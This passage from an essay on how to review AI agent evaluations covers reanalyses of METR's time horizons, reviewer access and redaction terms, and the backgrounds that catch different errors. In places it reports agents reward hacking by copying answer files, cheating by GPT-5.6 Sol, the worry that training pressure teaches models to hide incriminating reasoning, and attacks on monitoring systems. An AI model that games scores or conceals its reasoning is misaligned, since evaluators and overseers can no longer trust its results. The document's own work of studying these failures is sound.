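| Correct for random error in human times | perhaps 30% lower (0–60%) | perhaps 20% higher (0–50%) |
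| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | little change |
| Drop the weighting by family | less than 10% either way | less than 10% either way |

Most of these changes lower the 50% horizons, suggesting that METR's headline figures for the newest models are somewhat too high. Nearly all the revised estimates stay within the published intervals, but mainly because those intervals are so wide. Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any choice of analysis, since a different set of tasks could often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

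To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing results. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because closely related tasks would have stayed in the data. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every agent predicted best. His figures imply that this curve would put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared steepness gave more accurate predictions than METR's standard analysis on 11 of their 12 measures. Together, these results make a fairly strong case for preferring the lower figure.

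The correction for human times is much less certain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimated times within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times were overestimated, so an agent that passes them gets too much credit. Barry added extra random error to the human times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25 to 40%. But doubling the error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%, so the extrapolation is shaky.

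Another correction has the opposite effect. METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates how long tasks take, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Barry's analysis did not account for those failures. The two corrections could largely cancel out, so a reviewer who knew about only one might be confident but wrong about the direction of the error.

### Treating tasks like exam questions

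METR's analysis gives two tasks the same predicted difficulty if people take the same time to complete them. Exam designers have a more flexible method, item-response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Both are latent variables, meaning they can't be observed directly. The method treats agents as students and tasks as questions when it is applied to METR's data.

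An outside reanalysis in February 2026 did this with Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with explicit prior assumptions. It allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and found that they differed widely. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for an AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

The reanalysis then tried four shapes for the growth of AI ability. One was the steady doubling in METR's chart, two were faster, and one levelled off. All four fit the agents' results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. AI models almost never reached a horizon of one month if growth levelled off, but eventually did under each of the other three shapes.

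A member of METR's staff replied that the chart goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and he expected some of these shapes to fit the earlier years badly. The reanalyst added the older data and found that all four shapes still fitted about equally well. METR's data therefore can't be used to tell which kind of growth will continue, and anyone who extends the line by several years is relying mostly on prior beliefs about AI progress.

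According to the reanalysis, METR's 80% horizons were also about ten times too long. Suppose one-hour tasks are equally likely to be easy, average or hard, and an agent passes 98% of the easy ones, 80% of the average ones and 20% of the hard ones. Its success rate is 80% on a typical one-hour task but only 66% on one chosen at random, so its 80% horizon for a random task must be shorter than an hour. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The reanalysis gave 21 minutes for typical tasks and less than one minute for random tasks.

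The reanalyst had assumed that METR calculated its figure for typical tasks. The METR staff member explained that the figure is closer to the one for random tasks, because METR fits its curve to every task of a given length, including the hard ones. The reanalyst conceded that he had described METR's method wrongly, but he still doubted that the figure was a true average over random tasks.

A statistician who works with METR agreed that the random-task figure was the right one to estimate. But his own Bayesian model put the 80% horizons of recent leading models about twice as high as METR's. He suspected the difference came from the human times. METR's data file has a column showing whether each time was measured or estimated. The reanalysis had treated both kinds alike, so errors in the estimates looked like real variation in difficulty. The statistician had used only tasks with measured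 times. The reanalyst replied that he had mostly used the data as he found it, without looking into how METR had estimated the times.

The claim of a tenfold error is probably wrong, since the statistician's model and most of Barry's alternatives suggest that the 80% horizons are too low, if anything. The reanalyst was clearly skilled in latent-variable models, and his point about forecasts still held after the exchange, but he didn't know how METR had produced the data. A reviewer of the statistics needs to have experience with clustered data and latent variables and to talk to someone who knows where each column came from.

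Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory to test another of METR's assumptions, that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. It mostly does, but it barely rises for tasks that take between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. Allowing for this substantially changed the horizons of six GPT-4-era models and moved some of them outside METR's intervals, but it made almost no difference for the strongest models.

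The relationship may not stay regular for tasks longer than 30 hours. Another flat stretch there could make a small improvement look like a huge jump, and checking the fit of METR's standard curve would not reveal the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, which seems especially important now that METR has added much longer tasks.

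### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

Some of these criticisms mainly concern how long the horizons are, and others concern how fast they are growing. If every reported horizon were ten times too long, the doubling time would be unchanged, but milestones would arrive later than the chart suggests. Ten times is about 3.3 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, the delay would be about 13 months. An error like this matters a great deal to someone deciding what an agent can do today, but much less to someone asking whether AI is improving quickly.

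An error changes the trend if it affects older and newer models differently. The regularisation mistake did so, but it changed the trend only slightly. If correcting it cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 20% and left the original GPT-4's unchanged, the number of doublings between the two models would fall from 8.0 to about 7.7, and the doubling time would be about 4% longer than the uncorrected figures implied.

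The January 2026 change of task suite had a larger effect. It lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The doubling time was about 20% shorter, so the growth rate was about 26% higher, although METR described the change as 20% faster progress. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites may not measure quite the same thing.

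The choice of models can also affect the result. *Think Fast* (2026) measures time horizons for models that answer without first reasoning in writing. The doubling time of these horizons barely changed, from 373 days to 368, when the analysis described the errors in human times differently. But when it included GPT-2 and GPT-3, the doubling time depended on an arbitrary minimum horizon that the researchers had to choose, so they left both models out.

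The trend also depends on the standard of success. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing agents with people's actual success rates, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. By that standard, agents would match people at tasks of any length in roughly 2026 or 2027. But METR has put little weight on its human success rates because it thinks people had too little incentive to finish the long tasks. This seriously weakens the argument, since people who give up early make the agents look better by comparison.

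If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, its human completion times would be too short for the hardest tasks, and its measured doubling time would be too long. This possible bias remains untested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check it.

The long-run trend has held up well so far. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their plot of each model's estimated ability, once rescaled, was almost identical to METR's chart of time horizons. Claims about the last few months are much weaker. Lee noted that Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. If the newer figure is 30% too high relative to the older one, the true increase is about 54%, and an error of that size is well within the range that Barry's alternatives produce.

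## Access and procedure in external reviews so far

METR's public files were enough for most of those statistical checks, but a statistician who has only a table of passes and failures must assume that every entry is correct. Reviewers' access limits what they can find, so readers of a review need to know what access the reviewer had.

### What each level of access allows

Suppose an evaluator reports that Agent A passed 12 of 20 long tasks and concludes that it can do a week's work unaided. A reviewer with only the published report can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and object that 20 tasks is a small sample. A reviewer who also has the task data and analysis code can recalculate the result, and may notice that nine of the 12 passes came from one group of similar tasks.

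The transcripts might then show that Agent A passed four of those nine tasks by copying the answer from a file. A reviewer who can open and rerun the private tasks can delete the file and see whether the agent still passes. The rerun requires the same model, but the developer may have withdrawn the early version the evaluator tested.

Even with a rerun, a reviewer could not tell whether the developer had trained Agent A on similar tasks or had penalised it for mentioning cheating in its written reasoning. Such a penalty could make the transcripts show less cheating than took place. Only the developer has records of Agent A's training, and a reviewer who sees them usually still depends on the developer to have kept them accurately and to choose the right ones to share.

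A reviewer can have one kind of access without the others. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of its report. The reviewers could read text that the public could not, but they had to rely on Anthropic's account of its tests. Hands-on access can reveal problems that reading would probably miss. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

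METR is usually an evaluator, but it has also published formal reviews of developers' own reports and methods. The procedures in these reviews are useful models for anyone reviewing an evaluator.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tried to fine-tune it to be dangerous in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, to learn how far a malicious user could get. METR (2025) reviewed the method. OpenAI asked for recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, would improve elicitation or add evaluations, and would take no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

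OpenAI gave METR and other outside reviewers an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. By its own count, OpenAI implemented eight:

| Kind of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
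| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI put the total at nine, possibly because it included one that METR considered only partly addressed. It accepted most of the advice on elicitation and declined most of the suggested extra evaluations. OpenAI gave METR its reasons for declining, but METR's post discusses only the six urgent recommendations. For OpenAI's account, the post refers readers to the company's model card.

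Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test. An earlier model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so the result on this test could have decided whether OpenAI classed a model's capability as "High". METR asked for more checks on the test. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI also added training data that more closely resembled the test.

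In the partly addressed recommendation, METR asked for clear criteria for the "High" classification. OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. METR could therefore confirm that the experiments had improved, but could not determine what result OpenAI would have considered dangerous.

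METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so OpenAI had to approve the post. METR changed none of its conclusions but removed a comparison between the draft and published versions of OpenAI's paper, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The comparison was about how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria, so readers lost evidence on the point METR considered unresolved.

The review's timing was a strength because METR gave its advice early enough for OpenAI to run some of the tests it suggested. A reviewer who sees just the finished report can only point out that a test is missing.

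### Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gave the main claims separate ratings for the adequacy of the information, the quality of the reasoning, and METR's agreement. METR could therefore agree that the risk was very low while finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion.

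The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. METR also thought the wording might have led staff to understate what the model could do, since one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

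Five of the 16 participants initially gave less reassuring answers. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. A reviewer with only the published report would be unlikely to find this kind of error.

Anthropic gave METR a private supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research, the survey questions and details of the follow-ups. METR also used material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Because METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, it could say that it had no reason to suspect strong pressure on the five employees, but it could not rule it out.

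METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. Opus 4.6 had been public for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research, and METR had itself evaluated the model. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

According to the appendix on process, METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, and delivered two final versions on 27 April. One version covered Anthropic's report as it then stood. The other anticipated that Anthropic would correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and describing the harness improvements as "modest", as the survey had. METR's other objections, including the one about the 50% answer option, appear in both versions.

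METR published both versions of its review in May and recommended the one about the original report. If it had published only the updated version, Anthropic could have corrected its mistakes without most readers learning about them. METR also promised another review if Anthropic's revisions materially affected METR's opinion. Its list of posts up to 5 November 2026 does not include one.

Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information and to veto the whole review, but did neither. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have asked questions if the review had not appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redaction but not a general veto.

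### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

METR got better terms for its next review of the same topic. According to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR read a private version of the August report and a large amount of internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

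Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording may have been accurate, but readers needed the private version to see how close the estimate was to two.

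METR wrote this review alongside its wider assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of what it could see, which included scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, staff surveys, the amount of code employees produced and about 15 interviews. Some particularly sensitive topics were off limits in the interviews, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases. METR's understanding of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detail, which is a good reason to be cautious about any review based on a developer's summaries.

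METR's full assessment was about 100 pages long before Anthropic heavily redacted it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least tell which parts of the argument they are taking on trust. After publication, ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic co-founder McCandlish had promised the company would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress, including where it stood against its safety policy.

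### Redactions and the developer's answers

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts against the people it works for in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a more thorough way to handle redactions. Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted versions of the report and asked it to comment publicly on how much had been removed, whether the stated reasons were justified, whether the redactions were reasonably balanced against transparency, and whether any redaction was material to METR's disagreements. METR asked for a public summary of one redacted passage that mattered to its conclusions, and Anthropic added some details.

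METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment depended on, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. The correction was important because a model under such pressure might learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

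METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It had completed only one interview by publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but METR reported the number, so readers can judge that. METR also acknowledged that it could not directly verify some of Anthropic's estimates of the scale of training.

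The drafts changed a lot during the review. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. For Anthropic's later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, and recommended the review of the earlier version.

### Reviews of evaluators' own reports

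Evaluators' own reports don't seem to get formal outside reviews. METR's list of its posts from June 2023 to November 2026 includes six formal reviews of developers' reports or methods, but no outside review of METR's own. That list may well leave out what other people write about METR. The LessWrong forum's list of posts about METR, *METR (org)*, includes *Review of METR's public evaluation protocol*, which two users, nahoj and JaimeRV, posted in mid-2024.

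The protocol was METR's example of how developers and evaluators should test models for dangerous autonomous abilities. METR's *Resources* calls it a "beta" and warns readers to expect many bugs and mistakes. An outside review was well timed, because METR could have corrected the method before relying on it. But the review seems to have attracted little attention. About a year later, it still showed no comments on LessWrong and had a vote score of 10, compared with 241 for a post about METR's time-horizon paper.

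Neither list would reliably include peer review for a conference, a replication in a journal, or an assessment commissioned by The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research publicly, so they can't rule out formal reviews of METR's work. They do suggest that published formal reviews are rarer than reanalyses by volunteers. METR's time horizons have had several such reanalyses. ErnestScribbler, Nguyen and Fithian, and the Bayesian reanalysis all reworked METR's numbers, and Witkin examined its tasks and human times.

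Volunteers have also checked other METR research. In mid-2025 METR pointed readers to an economist's statistical replication of its trial of how AI tools affect programmers' speed, and to reviews of the trial by a senior engineer at GitHub and a co-founder of Google Docs. METR cited these as evidence that the paper was well received, so they are unlikely to be a balanced sample of the criticism.

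Volunteer reviewers choose what to check and can use only public material. A famous chart with downloadable data will therefore attract several reanalyses, while the scoring of an unreleased model's transcripts may get none.

Developers often read an evaluator's report before publication, but this is a different kind of check from an external review. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because METR had received sensitive information. OpenAI has an interest in how such a report reads. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR said the public report left out details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of this affected the conclusions. He may well be right, but outsiders could not check his claim against the missing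 extracts.

Evaluators' reviews of developers are also weaker when no one reviews the evaluators' own work. METR agreed with Anthropic in the February case partly because of its own measurements of Opus 4.6, including a time-horizon estimate that was very uncertain and depended heavily on a handful of tasks. METR had other evidence about Opus 4.6, but in a closer case an error in the evaluator's measurements could change its verdict on the developer's report.

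### What a reviewer can vouch for in confidence

A reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can vouch for facts they have checked. For example, they might say that they read all 40 successes on an evaluator's longest tasks and agreed with the scoring of 37. They could also confirm that the private tasks match the published description, or that the redactions fall into the stated categories. Readers can use such statements without seeing the material, especially when the statements include numbers. The reviewer can't vouch for documents they haven't seen or for measurements that only the developer could make.

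Conclusions from ambiguous evidence are harder to take on trust. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence about Anthropic's research speed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that people are too quick to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. She points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Her argument is strong for overall verdicts on risk but much weaker for narrow questions, such as whether a scorer passed runs it should have failed.

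If companies can veto publication, any published assurance is less informative. Suppose reviewers complete ten reviews, seven of them favourable, and companies block two of the three unfavourable ones. The public then sees seven favourable reviews out of eight, or 88% instead of 70%. Announcing every review when it starts would reveal that two were missing. A right to redact does less damage, as long as the reviewer can still publish a verdict and say how much of it depends on the redacted material.

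UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has given up its right to block METR's assessments under a new arrangement. Anthropic can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators with the lowest level of access, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

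Apollo Research's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI also covers information from conversations with employees. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish this information unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

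These agreements give evaluators access to developers. Someone reviewing the evaluator would probably need permission from both organisations, because the evaluator controls its private tasks but the developer may control who sees an unreleased model's transcripts. Before testing starts, while it can still decline the work, an evaluator that wants outside review should therefore negotiate the right to show those transcripts to a reviewer.

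## Which backgrounds catch which errors

Even with full access, reviewers mostly find the faults they were trained to look for. A penetration tester, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, may notice that a scorer accepts attacks that would never work, and a statistician may notice that most of an agent's successes came from nearly identical tasks, but each may miss what the other finds. Checking an agent evaluation requires knowing how agents run, what work or danger the tasks represent, and how to draw conclusions from a limited sample. Few people know all of this well, so a report that will influence an important decision needs a small panel of reviewers.

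### What each kind of reviewer can find

Some faults are obvious only to practitioners, people who do the tested work for a living. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents had programmed competently, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The table compares practitioners with other kinds of reviewer.

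| Background | Likely to find | Likely to miss | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent engineer | Missing tools, lost memory, tight budgets, reward hacking | Unrepresentative tasks, small samples, weak human baselines | OpenAI's staff saw that a harness was discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning |
| Practitioner of the tested occupation | Unrealistic tasks, unfair scoring, work that professionals would reject | Harness faults, contamination, statistical errors | Authors rejected both agent-written papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues |
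| Statistician | Badly fitted curves, overconfident ranges, related results treated as independent | Faulty tasks, undetected cheating, quirks in how the evaluator recorded the data | Nguyen and Fithian measured how alike repeated attempts at METR's tasks are |
| Measurement specialist | Tests of the wrong ability, unsuitable comparison groups, unreliable human scoring | Software bugs, harness faults, memorised answers | No clear case, though Witkin's criticism of METR's human times is of this kind |
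| Specialist in the feared harm | Tests that leave out the hard part of an attack, weak safeguards | Sampling and statistical errors, harness faults | AI Security Institute experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 |
| Professional auditor | Missing records, undisclosed conflicts of interest, claims that don't match the files | Invalid tests with complete paperwork | None by a professional auditor, though METR found a missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey |

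The middle columns give reasoned expectations, not measurements, because nobody seems to have given the same agent report to people with different training and counted the faults each group found. The cases come from developers, evaluators and outside researchers because formal reviews of evaluators' reports are rare. People can also have more than one of these backgrounds, so a statistician who has spent a year building agents belongs in two rows.

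The auditor's contribution may be the least familiar. Suppose a report says that two people independently checked every suspicious run. An auditor would pick 25 of those runs and ask for both people's dated notes. If four runs have only one set of notes, the statement is false, and the auditor can show this without understanding the runs. But if both people used the same poor definition of cheating, the auditor would probably miss the problem because the notes would be complete.

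Specialists in the type of harm being assessed may have knowledge that they can't publish. The UK AI Security Institute argues that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use such knowledge to assess risks to national security. The institute is describing its own strengths, but the claim is plausible. For example, someone who has studied real attacks on power stations would know at which steps attackers usually fail, and could check whether the evaluation's tasks include those steps.

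### Evidence on how much expertise matters

In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, two research teams had written but not yet made public their papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not have memorised the findings or looked them up. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The authors graded the agents' two papers on a six-point conference scale, giving one a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject").

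Some of the authors' objections required little specialist knowledge. One agent was looking for a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model is suited to. It tried several of the model's internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the agent's paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap", and most trained researchers would have noticed the problem. He also saw that the paper added little to two earlier studies, but someone from another field could easily have missed that.

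The agents had to get reviews from AI tools as they worked, so the experiment also shows how the experts' criticisms differed from a model's. One tool was a second agent that saw only the paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the experts' objections, including the unjustified leap. But it listed the serious objections among many minor ones and usually gave a "Weak Reject", which was milder than either expert's verdict. The experts' main advantage was knowing which faults were fatal. Since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the second agent would have recognised a good one.

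There are also reasons to be cautious about the experts' verdicts. They knew that AI had written the papers, they had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they were co-authors of the study. Several members of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have released the reviews so that other experts can disagree. Bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the scores were low and the objections were specific.

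General expertise in AI was a less reliable guide, so a reviewer who knows the field well still has to check what the agent did. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy predicted the outcome. Ten expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and they did. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents fixed every technical problem except one bug in the harness. Seven of eleven expected the agents to cherry-pick or otherwise manipulate their results, but the team read the logs and found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments.

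In a larger study of scientific peer review, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human referees and the rest from three AI models. A scientist from the relevant subfield decided whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the evidence for it was sufficient. The scientists also chose the best and worst human referee for each paper.

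| Source of the criticisms | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human referee | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human referee | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best referees, but a larger share of their correct criticisms were important. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2 had a statistically significant lead over the best referees. Each model could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the referees had no limit. The best referees earned about twice as many top ratings in total as GPT-5.2 (544 to 259), so an author who wanted to hear about as many real problems as possible would still have preferred the best referee.

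Of the scientists' 260 comments on the models' weaknesses, 54 were about the models not knowing what a field considers normal. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not giving enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps those details internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. An outsider may sometimes be right to question a field's habits, but someone who doesn't know them can't tell whether a paper has an unusual lapse or is following standard practice.

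Of 132 comments on the models' strengths, 45 praised their checks of statistics and methods and 28 praised them for reading the authors' code, which one expert admitted to rarely doing because it takes so much time. The models were therefore strong on general methods and weaker on the customs of a particular field, roughly as one might expect of a capable human outsider. Kim and colleagues did not compare human referees by background, though, so the parallel is only suggestive.

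Their evidence for using several reviewers is more direct. Only about a quarter of one human referee's criticisms also appeared in another referee's review of the same paper. In a simulation with 53 of the papers, panels of three humans produced an average of 3.9 fully sound criticisms per paper that only one panel member raised. Replacing one human with a model left this number unchanged, but three models produced only 1.8 because they tended to repeat one another. An AI reviewer therefore seems useful as one member of a panel, especially for reading code, but several AI reviewers are a poor substitute for human ones.

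These findings concern scientific papers that good journals went on to publish, and newer models have replaced the three in the study. The scientists' ratings were also partly subjective. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. Reviewers of agent evaluations have fewer settled standards, so they may well disagree more.

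### The empirical reviewer from economics or psychology

Economists and psychologists already know how to ask many of the questions a review needs. For example, someone who had never used an agent could find several limitations in the experiment on AI research.

A reviewer with statistical training would start with the sample size. Two rejections out of two papers are weak evidence about how often agents fail, because an agent that wrote an acceptable paper 40% of the time would still fail twice in a row 36% of the time. The details of the papers are stronger evidence, because both were far below the standard and had similar faults.

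They would also look for a human baseline. No researchers new to the questions worked on them for six days with the same budget, so the experiment can't show whether the agents did worse than people would have under those limits. The missing baseline doesn't weaken the finding that the agents failed to write publishable papers, but it would matter a great deal to someone comparing agents with junior researchers. A psychologist might also suggest mixing in papers by people and hiding who wrote each one.

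The grading itself is uncertain. Kirgis and colleagues describe two trials in which separate NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions and disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. An empirical reviewer would therefore ask for at least two graders per paper, particularly when a score is close to the threshold.

Economists are also used to asking whether a result would hold elsewhere. An agent that fails at an original research question might do well at speeding up a program, where it can measure its progress after every change. If most AI development consists of that kind of work, two failed papers are weak evidence of how much agents could accelerate it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of AI development is open-ended.

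Other parts of the review are much harder for a newcomer. The bug in the harness crashed the agent's session 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, and at each restart the agent lost some of the information it had accumulated about the project. An economist might see a routine error message and not realise this. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the crashes mattered much, since the two runs produced similarly bad papers. They also repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, and most of the same failures recurred. The economist would notice that this rerun changed both the model and the harness, so it can't isolate the effect of either. An agent engineer would be better placed to judge whether Codex was set up well.

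Contamination has no close equivalent in most research on people, since survey participants have rarely memorised the questions beforehand. If an agent does better on older tasks, a psychologist might conclude that those tasks are easier, whereas someone familiar with AI would check whether their solutions had been online for longer.

Reward hacking is also easy to mishandle. A researcher who catches a participant cheating will often exclude that person. With agents, cheating can be so common that excluding it changes the result, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. An empirical reviewer can understand the effect of each scoring rule once someone explains it, but may not think to look for cheating.

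Results also go out of date much faster than economists and psychologists are used to. According to Kim and colleagues, papers at major science journals typically take 100 to 160 days from submission to publication. METR's January 2026 estimate of how long agents' horizons take to double falls within that range, so they could double during one ordinary journal review. A reviewer should give the model and test date with every statement about what agents can do. Criticisms of the method stay valid longer, because a biased sample of tasks will still be biased when the evaluator tests the next model.

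### A short preparation

Three exercises might give an empirical reviewer enough practical knowledge to work with an agent engineer, but nobody has tested whether they help reviewers find more errors.

The reviewer would begin with one public task, perhaps one of the 34 that METR has published. They should attempt it themselves first if they can, then watch an agent attempt it, then run the agent again with one setting changed, such as the token limit or the available tools. Watching an agent fail for an hour because it can't open a file probably teaches a reviewer more about harnesses than reading a long description would.

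Next they would read about 20 transcripts, half from successful runs and half from failed ones. For each, they would write down why the agent succeeded or failed and whether the score was fair, then compare notes with an experienced engineer. The cases where the two disagree are the most useful. For a harder exercise, they could read the logs that Kirgis and colleagues released for one of their two research questions, predict the experts' main criticisms, and then read the experts' review.

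Reviewers should reproduce one published figure, such as METR's 50% time horizon for a single agent and the range around it, then recalculate it without one family of tasks to see how much it changes. They should also find out where each column of the data came from. The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data went wrong partly because it treated measured and estimated human times alike, even though its author was good at statistics.

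The exercises might take a week or two. They would not qualify an economist to approve a harness, but they should make it easier for the economist to recognise when to ask for help. An organiser could test this fairly simply by planting errors in an agent report, giving the exercises to a randomly chosen half of a group of economists and psychologists, and counting how many errors each half finds.

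### Formal criteria in Europe and in industry

The most specific official criteria are in the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission (2025) published. The code is voluntary, though CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers its safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. Under the code, teams that evaluate a model must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The code suggests several ways to show this:

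- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or comparable experience if the field is new.

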